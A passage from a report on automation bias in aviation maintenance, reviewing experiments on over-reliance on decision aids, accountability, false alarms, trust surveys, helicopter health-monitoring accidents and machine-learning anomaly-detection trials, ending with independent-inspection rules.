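| Correct responses to the 88 events where the monitor was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the monitor did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
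| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |

Students with the monitor missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average in its results implies 59%.) All but one of the aided students also followed at least one wrong instruction, and as a group they followed 65% of them, even though an accurate gauge on the same screen contradicted each one.

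The students with the monitor did better overall than the unaided group, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The monitored group gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events where the monitor was wrong. The monitor was therefore worth having if all errors were equally serious, but it did more harm than good if the errors it caused were on average more than about 1.8 times as serious as the errors it prevented.

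A maintenance organisation can count the damage that inspectors find with a tool's help, but it cannot easily count the damage they miss with the tool and would have found without it. Total findings can therefore rise even if inspectors using the tool miss more of one kind of damage, which could be the kind that matters most.

The students underestimated the monitor's reliability but still acted on its mistakes, so excessive trust does not explain why they followed it. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount.

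People who believed that the monitor made responses more accurate also tended to make more errors, as did people who believed that it allowed them to hand over responsibility for the gauges and map. The correlations with error rates ranged from 0.44 to 0.66, but they do not show whether the beliefs or the errors came first. Someone who had stopped watching the gauges might say afterwards that the monitor was responsible for them.

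### A second person

Maintenance organizations already guard against individual lapses by adding people, such as a second inspector for a critical task. Skitka's next experiment tested whether a partner would help, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch for events and worked on multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

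The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Across all groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

Diffusion of responsibility is one explanation. Skitka cites Harkins and Szymanski (1989), in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. But the co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, which could explain their result just as well. The co-pilot experiment shows that a partner who shares the screen, the aid and a heavy workload may add nothing. A partner who examined the evidence separately, without seeing the aid's answer, might have done better, but the experiment did not test that.

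The same study also varied what the students learned beforehand. One group was told that they could verify the monitor's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. A third group learned about the tendency to over-rely on aids, about omission and commission errors, and about how to avoid them. The first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically reliable. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference.

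This qualifies the 2010 review's conclusion about training. Explaining the errors to people cut commission errors by about a third, but ordering them to verify had no reliable effect. Neither reduced omission errors, perhaps because no message prompted people to check, as with an unmarked image.

### Whether a signature makes people check

Someone who must sign for a job has a reason to get it right, and regulators rely on this. In research, accountability usually means expecting to have to justify one's performance to someone else. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested its effect in *Accountability and Automation Bias*.

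The participants were again students in a simulated cockpit, with an aid that missed some events and gave some wrong instructions. The experimenters held one group accountable for overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or their tracking of the target. A comparison group was not accountable for anything. Participants accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors.

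The researchers traced omission errors to lapses in watching the instruments. They traced commission errors to a failure to consider other information and a belief that the aid's judgement was superior. Accountability for accuracy plausibly reduces both kinds of error, since people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to collect evidence for it. Accountability for speed gives them no such reason and may encourage them to accept the aid's answer without checking further.

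Maintenance staff can easily face both kinds of accountability at once. The person who signs the certificate is answerable for the work, and also for delays if a manager asks every morning why an aircraft is late. Delays have more immediate consequences for the signer, because the manager will ask about them the next morning, while a missed crack may not be found for years.

The evidence from professional pilots is less encouraging than that from students. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment with pilots of computerised airliners in which accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), had described the same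 pattern among students and pilots.

Accountability may work only when people feel accountable. It is also possible that conscientious pilots both check more and describe themselves as accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. The researchers found the link in a post hoc analysis, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Much like licensed engineers, the pilots already held licences and worked in a profession that expects them to answer for mistakes, so an experimenter's further demand for accountability may have added little.

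The pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared. Similarly, a technician may be honest but mistaken when telling an investigator that other evidence supported a tool's advice.

Later experiments also give mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which they identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among students the researchers had made accountable. In a hiring study that BrainFacts describes, by contrast, telling users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one combined score did.

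Much like a signature by itself, that reminder to the hiring users makes clear that the decision is theirs, but not that anybody will ask how they reached it. Another difference, which Wilkins notes in an Arizona State University thesis, is that earlier accountability experiments had an authority figure present. A technician signing at the end of a night shift may be alone.

A tool could also weaken the sense of responsibility that a signature depends on. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, a paper mainly about military systems, Cummings argues that decision aids can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their choices. Users who feel less responsible for a decision may also feel less need to defend it. The students who said that the monitor let them hand over responsibility fit this description, although they were responsible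 only for gauges on a screen.

Together, the experiments suggest that having to sign makes people check more carefully when they expect that they will soon have to explain how they weighed the evidence. A certificate that records only that the work is complete creates at most a weak expectation of this.

### False alarms and disuse

People also make the opposite mistake and reject a tool that could help them. In maintenance, the usual cause is probably false alarms, which are hard to avoid when damage is rare. For example, a tool might detect 90% of damage and wrongly mark 5% of undamaged images. If only one of 1,000 images shows damage, the tool will mark about 50 undamaged images and probably the damaged one, so fewer than one in 50 of its marks will be correct.

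If about 98% of a tool's marks are false alarms, an inspector who learns this by experience and rejects each mark after a glance will be right about 98% of the time. But this habit loses nearly all the benefit of the tool, because a glance may not be enough to recognise the rare real defect. Reducing false alarms usually makes the tool miss more defects. Inspectors do not notice these misses, so their complaints about false alarms push the developer towards missing more defects, which is the more dangerous error.

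False alarms mainly make people slower to act on an alert, while misses, if people discover them, make them less willing to relax when the tool gives no alert. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) starts from this difference and reports an experiment in which 68 people used a collision-avoidance aid for drones. The paper notes that it is unclear whether the difference arises from people's trust in the aid or because one type of error is easier to notice.

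The two causes would be hard to separate in a hangar. Every false alarm takes up an inspector's time, while most misses go unnoticed. An inspector could therefore ignore a tool's marks as a nuisance and still treat its unmarked images as safe, making errors of both disuse and omission in one shift. It would be wrong to say that this inspector trusts the tool too much or too little.

People do not always adjust quickly to a tool's failures. Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019) reviews experiments in which Riley let participants hand a simple task, sorting letters from numbers, to automation that was right 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of the students used it under normal conditions, while 50% did under heavy workload. The share did not fall after the automation failed. When Riley repeated the work with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

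### Stated trust and actual use

Recent research gives reasons to doubt that a maintenance organisation introducing an AI tool can measure risk by asking its staff how far they trust the tool.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 active-duty military aviators at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. Each aviator did four trials of a simulation with several tasks running at once, and automation was available for four of the tasks. The automation was right 70% of the time in some trials and 90% in others. The aviators filled in one questionnaire about their general readiness to trust technology and, after each trial, another about their trust in this system. The software recorded when they switched the automation on, whether they had been prompted to, and how long they left it on.

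The aviators' general trust predicted their trust in the system, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to hand over tasks that changed constantly, such as tracking a target, and they followed prompts more often when they rated their workload as high. Using the automation for 10% more of the time was associated with a score about one point higher, but not with a lower sense of workload.

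The workload result fits the attentional account, in which busy people rely on automation regardless of their opinion of it. But it is a correlation, and a prompt might itself make people feel busier. A sample of seventeen is also too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use. The study measured how long the automation was on, not how often the aviators accepted its errors.

Attitudes may predict how well people monitor an automated system better than they predict how often people switch it on. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students filled in a 20-item questionnaire on their potential for complacency. Those who scored above the middle were worse at spotting failures in an automated system and at tracking by hand. According to the results table for Skitka's first experiment, students who estimated that the monitor made more mistakes tended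 to make fewer errors themselves, but the text describes the opposite relationship.

Raees and Papangelis recommend measuring what people do in each case. They define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Neither trust nor average accuracy measures this. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without using any judgement, and an observer would see no problem until the system made a mistake.

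Their review also shows that the recent experiments were very different from work in a hangar. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments and had relevant expertise in only two. Twenty experiments used a sequence of steps, in which participants typically give their own answer before they see the advice. Only four presented the advice alongside the problem, as an image tool normally does if its marks appear as soon as the picture opens. The sequence makes it easy to measure how advice changes people's minds, but it also makes them think before they see the advice, so the results may understate over-reliance in workplaces where people don't have to do that.

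The reviewers found that attempts to improve reliance had positive results in seven of these studies, negative results in five and no clear effect in six.

### Complacency or sensible sampling

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, object to the whole idea of complacency, arguing that the term only renames the behaviour it is supposed to explain. An investigator finds that a person failed to notice something, calls the failure complacency, and then gives complacency as its cause.

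The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports, defines complacency in terms of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", as quoted by Gawron. This definition is open to criticism because, after an accident, any assumption that the system was fine looks unjustified. In 143 of the system's incident reports analysed by Jones and Endsley (1996), the main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate and less common reason.

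Moray and Inagaki (2000) make a related objection more formally in *Attention and Complacency*. A person monitoring several things can't watch all of them all the time. The best strategy is to decide how often to check each one by how likely it is to fail and how serious a failure would be. Something that rarely fails needs only occasional checks, so even a person who follows this strategy perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. Proving it requires working out how often the person should have checked and showing that they checked less often.

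For an image tool, such a standard might compare the cost of missing a defect with the cost of examining images. In the earlier example, 2 of the 932 unmarked images contained damage. Suppose that an inspector who examines a damaged image finds the damage 80% of the time. On average, the inspector must examine about 580 unmarked images to find one missed defect, so examining them all is worthwhile if a missed defect costs more than 580 times as much as examining one image. A crack in a primary structure clearly meets that condition. Cosmetic damage may not, in which case checking only a sample would be sensible, not complacent.

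The inspector rarely knows the tool's miss rate or how serious a miss would be. The miss rate, if it exists, comes from the developer's tests, and judging the seriousness of a miss requires engineering data about how damage grows. A technician who checks too little because nobody supplied the miss rate has made a reasonable guess that turned out wrong, which is different from neglecting a known risk.

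Some of the experiments withstand the objection because the standard in them is fairly clear. The students in Skitka's first study knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges could not, and they could check the gauges by glancing at another part of the screen. Students without the monitor caught 97% of the events that it failed to announce, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they tracked the target. The students with the monitor could apparently have watched the gauges without neglecting their main task. The 1993 experiment supports a similar argument, since volunteers with variable automation had the same jobs to do and caught far more failures, but it does not show exactly how often anyone should have looked.

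Later experiments have specified how much checking is enough. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, gave engineering students a tool that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. The researchers listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and measured complacency by how many of those readings the student failed to open. This measures checking directly, so whether a student counts as complacent or careful doesn't depend on whether the tool is right.

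An investigation in a hangar could use the same method if the procedures specified which images an inspector should examine among those the tool has not marked, and allowed time to do so. The investigator could then compare the inspector's records with that requirement. Without such a requirement, an investigator who calls the inspector complacent is reporting only that the tool and the inspector both missed a defect.

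## Evidence from inspection, troubleshooting and health monitoring

Researchers have studied maintenance staff far less than pilots. The CAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Maintenance and Inspection* (2002) calls their long neglect in human factors research a serious oversight. Fifteen years later, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) still found much less research on automation in maintenance than in flying. No published controlled experiment appears to have tested licensed aircraft technicians with an AI tool that is sometimes wrong. The evidence comes from inspection experiments without AI advice, interviews, a survey, changes to one company's electronic logs, accident investigations and trials of machine learning on helicopter data.

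### Experiments on finding defects

Industrial inspection typically has error rates of 20% to 30%, according to *Visual Inspection*, Judi See's 2012 literature review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

In *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades* (Aust, Mitrovic and Pons, 2021), fifty people from the industry, at three levels of expertise, each judged 24 images of blades. They judged 86.8% of the clean blades correctly and 66.8% of the dirty ones. Expertise affected how long they took but had no significant effect on accuracy.

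Dirt therefore accounted for a drop of 20 percentage points. If a maintenance organisation tests an image tool on freshly cleaned blades and compares the result with its inspectors' past record on dirty ones, it may credit the software with an improvement that came from the cleaning.

Participants in such experiments see plenty of damage, but a working inspector may see hardly any. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested how the rarity of a target affects searches. Volunteers looked for a tool among other objects in artificial images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything.

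The strength of the effect varies by task. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that it largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty responses. Wolfe and colleagues later found that allowing corrections did not eliminate the effect in harder images resembling baggage X-rays. None of these experiments used aircraft inspectors, and an inspector who can recheck a panel may do better than a volunteer pressing a key.

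If the effect does carry over, an image tool would concentrate it in the images the tool leaves unmarked. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, damage appears in about 26% of the marked images but only 0.2% of the unmarked ones. Inspectors would view the marked images in conditions that favour finding damage, and the unmarked ones in conditions much worse than the hardest in the 2005 experiment. Telling inspectors to open every image would not remove this difference.

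### Inspectors compared with software

*Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection of Aero Engine Blades* (Aust and Pons, 2022) compared the accuracy, consistency and inspection time of human operators, image-processing software, AI software and a 3D scanner. People did better than the software when both worked from images. The scanner did better than people when both had the blade itself, but it was much slower and cannot be used for some jobs, such as inspecting blades inside an assembled engine through a borescope. Aust and Pons concluded that the inspection software had to improve before anyone could rely on it for blades.

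Image recognition has advanced since 2022, so a newer model might reverse the first result. People and software worked separately in the study, so it can help a company choose between them, but it doesn't measure how well an inspector would do after seeing the software's answer. Two inspectors who are equally accurate without the software might respond quite differently when it finds no defects.

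Claims made for commercial tools are often about something other than how well they help find damage. *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) cites a claim by the manufacturer GE Aerospace that a blade inspection tool cuts inspection time by 50%. Faster inspection is useful, but the figure doesn't show whether the inspector finds more damage or less. The paper also describes AI-powered cameras and drones as more accurate than people at finding cracks and corrosion on airframes, but it reports no comparison.

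### A field study of automated diagnosis

Modern aircraft already diagnose many of their own faults. NLR's *Next Generation Aircraft and the possible risks for Maintenance* (2017) examined how this affects mechanics. It drew on interviews with 12 licensed mechanics who had moved from older aircraft to highly automated ones. Six worked for the Dutch armed forces and had moved from the Lynx helicopter to the NH90. The other six worked for KLM and had mostly moved from the Boeing 737 to the 787. Another 43 people, all maintenance instructors, took part in two workshops.

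The mechanics liked the automation and trusted its results, but reported that it sometimes lacked the right answer because its designers had not programmed it for the combination of events on the aircraft. The diagnostic software followed written rules and did not learn from data. But a technician using it, like one using a language-model assistant, may have to recognise that the real fault is not among those suggested.

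On older aircraft, mechanics had to understand a system well enough to detect, confirm and isolate a fault themselves. NLR was concerned that mechanics who rarely do this will lose the skill and then need it for the faults that the automation cannot solve. Interviewers asked mechanics how they thought their knowledge and skills had changed, but nobody tested their troubleshooting before and after the change.

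NLR lists complacency, automation bias and loss of skill as the main risks, based on the literature. The instructors heard a five-minute presentation of this list before they discussed the risks they saw in their own work, so their agreement is weak evidence that these are the main risks in practice. Twelve interviews also cannot establish how often mechanics accept a wrong diagnosis, although they can reveal a problem that researchers had overlooked.

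The NLR report cites a 1997 analysis by the consultancy Grey Owl Aviation, in which technicians who were actively troubleshooting caused only 6% of the in-flight engine shutdowns traced to human error. NLR takes this as support for the view that technicians make mistakes when they are not mentally engaged. Whether the figure supports that view depends on how much of all engine work is troubleshooting. If that share is also about 6%, troubleshooting is no safer than other engine work.

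### A survey of trust in AI

Miller and colleagues ran an online survey from June 2025 to February 2026 and received 102 complete responses. Of the respondents, 36% (about 37 people) were technicians, 33% were maintenance managers and 30% had other roles. On whether they trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, 37% said they did, 42% were neutral and 21% said they did not.

Most of the other headline percentages combine strong answers with lukewarm ones. The table separates them.

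| Question | Headline figure | "Very" or "extremely" | "Somewhat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions | 72% | 21% | 52% |
| Confident in the safety and reliability of AI | 67% | 28% | 38% |
| Consider training on the specific system important | 94% | 79% | 15% |
| Consider it important to be able to override AI and stay involved | 96% | 89% | 7% |

Respondents' wish for training and for the power to override AI is strong whether or not neutral answers are included, but the confidence in AI depends mostly on people who chose the middle answer. Neutral answers also affect the result on whether respondents would let an AI agent decide without them. Miller and colleagues conclude that 70% do not trust AI to make decisions, but that figure combines the 36% who disagreed with the 34% who were neutral. Another 29% would let it decide.

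The respondents completed an online questionnaire about AI and were not a random sample of maintenance staff. Even in a random sample of the same size, the 37% who trust AI would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The survey also included too few technicians to give a useful separate estimate for them.

Miller and colleagues regard the low level of trust as a shortcoming the industry should correct. Greater trust is an improvement only if the tools are accurate enough to justify it, and the survey did not measure the tools' accuracy or observe anyone using them. In the experiment with military aviators described earlier, trust did not predict use, so reporting low trust in a questionnaire does little to ensure that someone will reject a wrong result late in a shift.

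### A field study of electronic logs

Dela Peña (2026), in *Quantifying Safety-II in Aviation Maintenance*, tested language-processing software that checked technicians' routine electronic log entries at a maintenance organisation for signs of poor communication, such as ambiguous wording, missing times and unconfirmed instructions. In the baseline phase, the software only measured these signs. In the next phase, "Assist", it showed staff advisory warnings. In the last, "Nudge", the log also prompted them to acknowledge or repeat back information.

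The study reports that sign-off errors fell when Assist began and fell further under Nudge. Its main analysis compares the weekly trend before and after each change, adjusting for workload, shift, season and the mix of aircraft. Unlike a comparison of two averages, this can separate a sudden drop from an improvement that was already under way. But the study did not assign staff to the phases at random, so if managers introduced another improvement in the same week as the warnings, the analysis could attribute its effect to the software. The study could compare units that adopted the tool at different times, which makes such a coincidence less likely to explain the results.

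The study also tests whether better communication explains the fall in errors. Part of that link is built into the design, because the Nudge phase prompts people to confirm information and the communication scores count confirmations. The scores would rise even if staff clicked through the prompts without thinking.

The results therefore support only the conclusion that errors fell at about the time one organisation introduced the prompts. They do not show whether staff noticed when a warning was wrong. The software also checked the wording of a record, and a clear, complete entry can still describe a bad repair.

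### Accident finding: Super Puma G-REDL

Accident reports show how technicians responded to important warnings from monitoring systems. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated two such cases involving helicopters that served North Sea oil and gas platforms. Both helicopters' health monitoring systems processed sensor readings with formulas and thresholds chosen by engineers, not with modern AI. The AAIB investigates to prevent accidents and considers it inappropriate to use its reports to assign blame or liability.

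On 1 April 2009 a Eurocopter AS332 L2 Super Puma, registered G-REDL, fell into the North Sea after its main rotor gearbox failed. Both pilots and all 14 passengers died. According to the AAIB's *Initial Report 1 G-REDL* (2009), the helicopter's monitoring system recorded vibration around the engines, airframe and drive train, along with metal particles caught by magnetic plugs in the gearbox. The operator usually moved the data to a ground computer each day, and the computer calculated basic signatures so that staff could follow trends in individual components.

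On 25 March, when the helicopter G-REDL had 36 flying hours left, maintenance staff found a metallic particle on the chip detector of the epicyclic module, the part of the gearbox in which planet gears circle a central gear. The IMechE, the UK's professional body for mechanical engineers, reported that the operator began planning to replace the gearbox with one from a helicopter in heavy maintenance. But G-REDL kept flying with its original gearbox.

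The AAIB's *Initial Report 2 G-REDL* (2009) records that, after the particle was found, staff were in effect carrying out a checking procedure for the module's magnetic plug during those last hours, and that no sign of the coming failure appeared. On the final flight the recorder registered metal chips building up in the oil three minutes before the gear failed, according to FlightGlobal. The crew's first warning was a sudden loss of oil pressure, 20 seconds before the main rotor separated.

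The investigators attributed the gearbox failure to a fatigue fracture of a second stage planet gear. They could not rule out a material defect or damage from foreign debris as the origin of the crack. The AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011) names three contributory factors:

- the actions taken after the discovery of the particle meant that nobody recognised it as a sign of the gear's degradation;
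- the existing detection methods gave no further indication after 25 March;
- a ring of magnets fitted in the gearbox made it less likely that the detector would catch debris from the epicyclic module.

The last two factors explain why the quiet days after 25 March were poor evidence of a healthy gearbox. Suppose that one particle in ten came from a failing gear, and that later checks would reveal more debris in only half of those cases. A run of clean checks would lower the chance of a failing gear from 10% to about 5%. A technician who did not know that the magnets were catching debris would probably find the checks more reassuring than that. The same calculation applies when an AI tool raises one alert and then returns normal results. If the tool often misses that type of fault, the normal results provide little reassurance.

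### Accident finding: Sikorsky S-92A G-WNSR

In the second accident, the engineers received a strong warning in a form they could not read. The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018) describes in unusual detail what they saw.

The failing part was a bearing on the shaft that adjusts the angle of the tail rotor blades. A software tool estimated the condition of this and nearby bearings from vibration between 15 and 20 kilohertz. It divided the energy in that range by the helicopter's own average, so a normal reading was about 1.0. The alert limit was 1.75. On 27 December 2016, after 6.9 hours of operation that day, the system recorded its first reading above the limit. Readings rose during the last flight back to Aberdeen, and the final one was just over 17, nearly ten times the limit.

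That evening the shift supervisor gave the helicopter to a licensed engineer, whom the report calls Engineer A. He had just returned from an hour at home, where he had gone after police called him about an attempted break-in at his garage. He downloaded the data and opened the main diagnostic software, which showed everything green. The bearing tool was a separate program that did not raise alerts, so engineers had to open each graph and look for high readings themselves.

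The graph covered nearly three months, and the software had stretched its vertical scale to fit the highest reading. The red limit line, which Engineer A was used to seeing near the top, was now near the bottom. He had never seen a reading above the limit, but he knew from training that the scale adjusted itself, and he thought something was wrong. He asked Engineer B, a colleague working nearby.

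They both suspected a high reading and tried to zoom in on it. In the main software, dragging the mouse down and right or up and right enlarged a graph. In the bearing tool, only dragging down and right did, and dragging in any other direction zoomed out. The user guide gave the correct movement but didn't mention the difference. After several attempts they began to suspect a software glitch, and Engineer B went back to his own task.

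Engineer A was still uneasy and made a mental note to tell his supervisor. He then finished the scheduled maintenance, checked the work and completed the release at about 23:45, but by then he had forgotten the note. No work remained to hand over to the night shift, so he had no conversation that might have reminded him.

The operator's support team in Norway found the high readings the next morning, but the helicopter had already left. During the first leg, nine of the twelve data sets were above the limit, but the crew could not see them. As the helicopter lifted off from the Elgin platform, it swung 45 degrees to the right without any input from the crew. They landed, tried again, found the controls normal and attributed the swing to the wind. Minutes later, about four feet above the West Franklin platform, they lost all control of the tail rotor. The helicopter turned through 187 degrees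 and came to rest near the edge of the deck. None of the 11 people aboard was injured. The AAIB thought that an earlier loss of control would most likely have ended in an uncontrolled descent into the sea.

The AAIB names two causal factors. The bearing failed for a reason investigators could not determine, and that failure damaged the device controlling the tail rotor. The contributory factors it lists are human performance limitations, the design of the display, the undocumented difference in the zoom function, and staff not always using the method in the user guide.

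Engineer A looked at the graph, noticed the anomaly and tried to investigate, so he was not complacent in the sense used earlier. He also did not accept a clean result from the bearing tool. The two engineers attributed a warning to faulty software because they couldn't confirm it, although they had no other evidence that the software was faulty. The AAIB calls this mutual reinforcement. Engineer B saw the same screen and met the same obstacle, so his agreement added little, much as having a partner share the display did not help in the cockpit experiment described earlier.

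A technical support team was available at all hours, but the procedure was to contact it about alerts, and the engineers had not confirmed that they had an alert. A rule to treat an unreadable graph as an alert would have covered this case. Engineer A would also have had less to remember if he had been required to write down the anomaly before continuing.

Earlier detection would still have depended on when data was collected and downloaded. The operator downloaded data at least every five flying hours, more often than the 25 hours UK guidance allowed, but the failure came only about four flying hours after the first high reading. The system also sampled the sensors in turn, so each one provided data for only about 2% of the cruise.

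After the accident, the operator required a second licensed engineer to check before release. Newer software from the manufacturer showed all high readings on its opening page, so engineers no longer had to search for them. The manufacturer had raised the bearing limit in that software from 1.75 to 2.5 in 2015 to reduce false alerts, and restored the lower limit after the accident. G-WNSR's final reading would have exceeded either limit, but a less severe reading might not have exceeded the higher one.

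### Field trials of machine-learned anomaly detection

Machine learning was applied to helicopter maintenance before either accident. In 2002 a technician inspecting a Super Puma after a chip warning found a large crack in its main gearbox. The warning came by luck. Cracks of this type don't normally release metal, but a secondary crack had shed a fragment. The vibration readings had shown some trends, but the monitoring system had raised no alert. The UK aviation authority then funded a project to find such trends with what it called an "artificial intelligence" system, according to FlightGlobal's *UK CAA awards R&D contract intended to bring significant improvements*.

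The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes a system that GE Aviation developed and the operator Bristow Helicopters tried on its AS332L fleet, which had 15 helicopters at the start of the trial. Gearbox faults are too rare to provide enough training examples, so the developers trained models to recognise normal data instead.

For each component, the model represented past values of a group of vibration measurements as overlapping clusters. Some past data came from undetected faults and broken sensors, so the developers removed clusters that looked unrepresentative. They normally discounted 1% or 2% of the data this way, but chose 8% for this fleet because sensor faults were so common. The model then scored how well each new set of measurements fitted the remaining clusters. The later version converted this score to a probability of anomaly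 between 0 and 1 and raised an alert at 0.9. When this version was later applied to the 2002 data, the probability crossed the alert threshold about 40 hours before the gearbox was removed from the helicopter.

Bristow used the system in two trials alongside its existing monitoring, which compared measurements with conventional thresholds.

| Result | First trial, June to November 2006 | Second trial, January to December 2008 |
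|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from existing monitoring | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from anomaly detection | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Existing alerts per 100 flying hours | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Anomaly alerts per 100 flying hours | 14.9 | 13.6 |

The 2008 figure for existing monitoring is a count of raw alerts, some of which the operator could choose to filter out, so machine learning did not dramatically reduce the number of alerts. Its possible benefit was in which problems it detected and how early it detected them.

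The project report describes 15 cases from each period. In six of the first 15, the new system identified a fault that existing monitoring had not. Five of these were faults in the monitoring equipment and one was a possible gearbox fault. Finding a broken sensor is useful because it can hide a real defect, but it is different from finding mechanical damage such as a cracked gear. In the second 15, only one case was a possible fault that existing monitoring had missed. In nine others both systems responded, and the new one usually gave an earlier or clearer indication.

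The new system also missed a fault in the first trial. Existing monitoring raised alerts on the tail rotor gearbox, and inspectors found damage to three tail rotor bearings, but the anomaly model's scores changed too little to trigger an alert. The developers suspected that similar damage had contaminated the training data, or that a model combining eight measurements was not sensitive enough to a change in one. They added a model for the shaft measurements alone, which gave clear alerts when they ran it on the same data.

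Other alerts were never explained. One gear produced abnormal readings from the start of monitoring. Technicians checked the sensors and found nothing, and the readings drifted back to normal over about a month. A technician who had dismissed that alert would have seemed right, although nobody knows what caused the alert.

The main weakness of both trials is how the developers decided that a fault existed. They counted an indication as correct if the operator judged that maintenance was needed and the readings returned to normal afterwards. But replacing a gearbox can change the vibration readings whether or not the old one was defective. Dismantling the rejected parts would have been the best test, but Bristow could not obtain any report on the condition of components removed because of abnormal readings or metal contamination. The trials therefore give no reliable rate of missed faults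 or false alarms.

This also affects the choice of threshold. GE Aviation calculated that raising it from 0.9 to 0.98 would have cut the alerts in the second trial from 1,509 to 587, and that 14 of the 15 example cases would still have triggered an alert. But nearly all the examples were cases the system had flagged at 0.9, so they cannot be used to estimate how many faults it missed at both thresholds.

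The trials also did not test how ordinary technicians respond to alerts. In the second trial, GE Aviation's analysts reviewed the output and sent Bristow a daily report on what to investigate, so the people who had built the system filtered its alerts. An engineer interpreting the same output alone on a night shift might have reached different conclusions.

The CAA considered the system effective and practical, and by 2012 the manufacturer AgustaWestland had licensed it for one of its helicopters. The CAA's follow-up, *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012), applied the method to tail rotors, using data from three failures. The CAA concluded from this work, as the AAIB later noted in its report on G-WNSR, that methods able to detect an impending failure would be effective only if the helicopter itself displayed the results after each flight. G-WNSR did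 not have such a display in 2016.

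## When a human check verifies the tool

Aviation authorities required a second person to inspect certain maintenance work long before AI tools arrived. The inspection is useful because the second person examines the part rather than the first person's paperwork. Likewise, a check independently verifies an AI tool only if its result does not depend on the output being tested.

### Independent inspections

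Point 145.A.48 of the European maintenance regulation requires a maintenance organisation to use an error-capturing method after every critical maintenance task. EASA defines a critical maintenance task as one that involves assembling or disturbing a system or part, where an error could directly endanger the flight. Reconnecting flight control cables is a typical example.

The usual method is an independent inspection. Under the official guidance on that point, an authorised person performs or supervises the task and takes full responsibility for it, and an independent qualified person then inspects the result. On a flight control, the second person checks that every disturbed part is correctly assembled and locked, and that the control moves freely, in the right direction and through its full range. This person needs suitable training and experience but not the authority to sign a release.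 The authorised person signs only after a satisfactory inspection, and the work card identifies both people. If unforeseen circumstances leave only one person available, that person may reinspect the work alone. An organisation that failed to roster a second person cannot use this exception.

In the United States, section 121.369 requires an airline's manual to list the work that needs a required inspection, including at least any item that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. Under section 121.371, anyone who did the work may not perform its required inspection. The inspector must also work under the supervision and control of an inspection unit, which the European rule does not require.

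Both systems require separate people but allow them to use the same source of information. If a technician and an independent inspector both judge a hidden fastener from an image that the same AI tool has cleared, they satisfy the rules but share a source of error. Similarly, the two engineers who looked at G-WNSR's bearing data saw the same unreadable graph.

A check on an AI tool needs to be independent in two of the meanings that EASA's 2024 concept paper gives the word. The first is a separation of responsibilities that allows an objective evaluation, and the inspection rules provide this. The second is a design that makes one cause unlikely to produce several failures.

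The European rule also leaves out much of the work that image tools do. Photographing a panel with an infrared camera involves no assembly and disturbs nothing, so it is not a critical maintenance task under EASA's definition. If the technician finds a crack, its repair may need an independent inspection, but the rule does not require anyone to check the panel again when the technician finds nothing.

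### An example with 20 defects

In an invented example, an aircraft has 20 defects visible in a set of images. An inspector working alone misses 20% of them, or four, while the AI tool misses 10%, or two. The inspector's 20% miss rate is within the usual range for industrial inspection.

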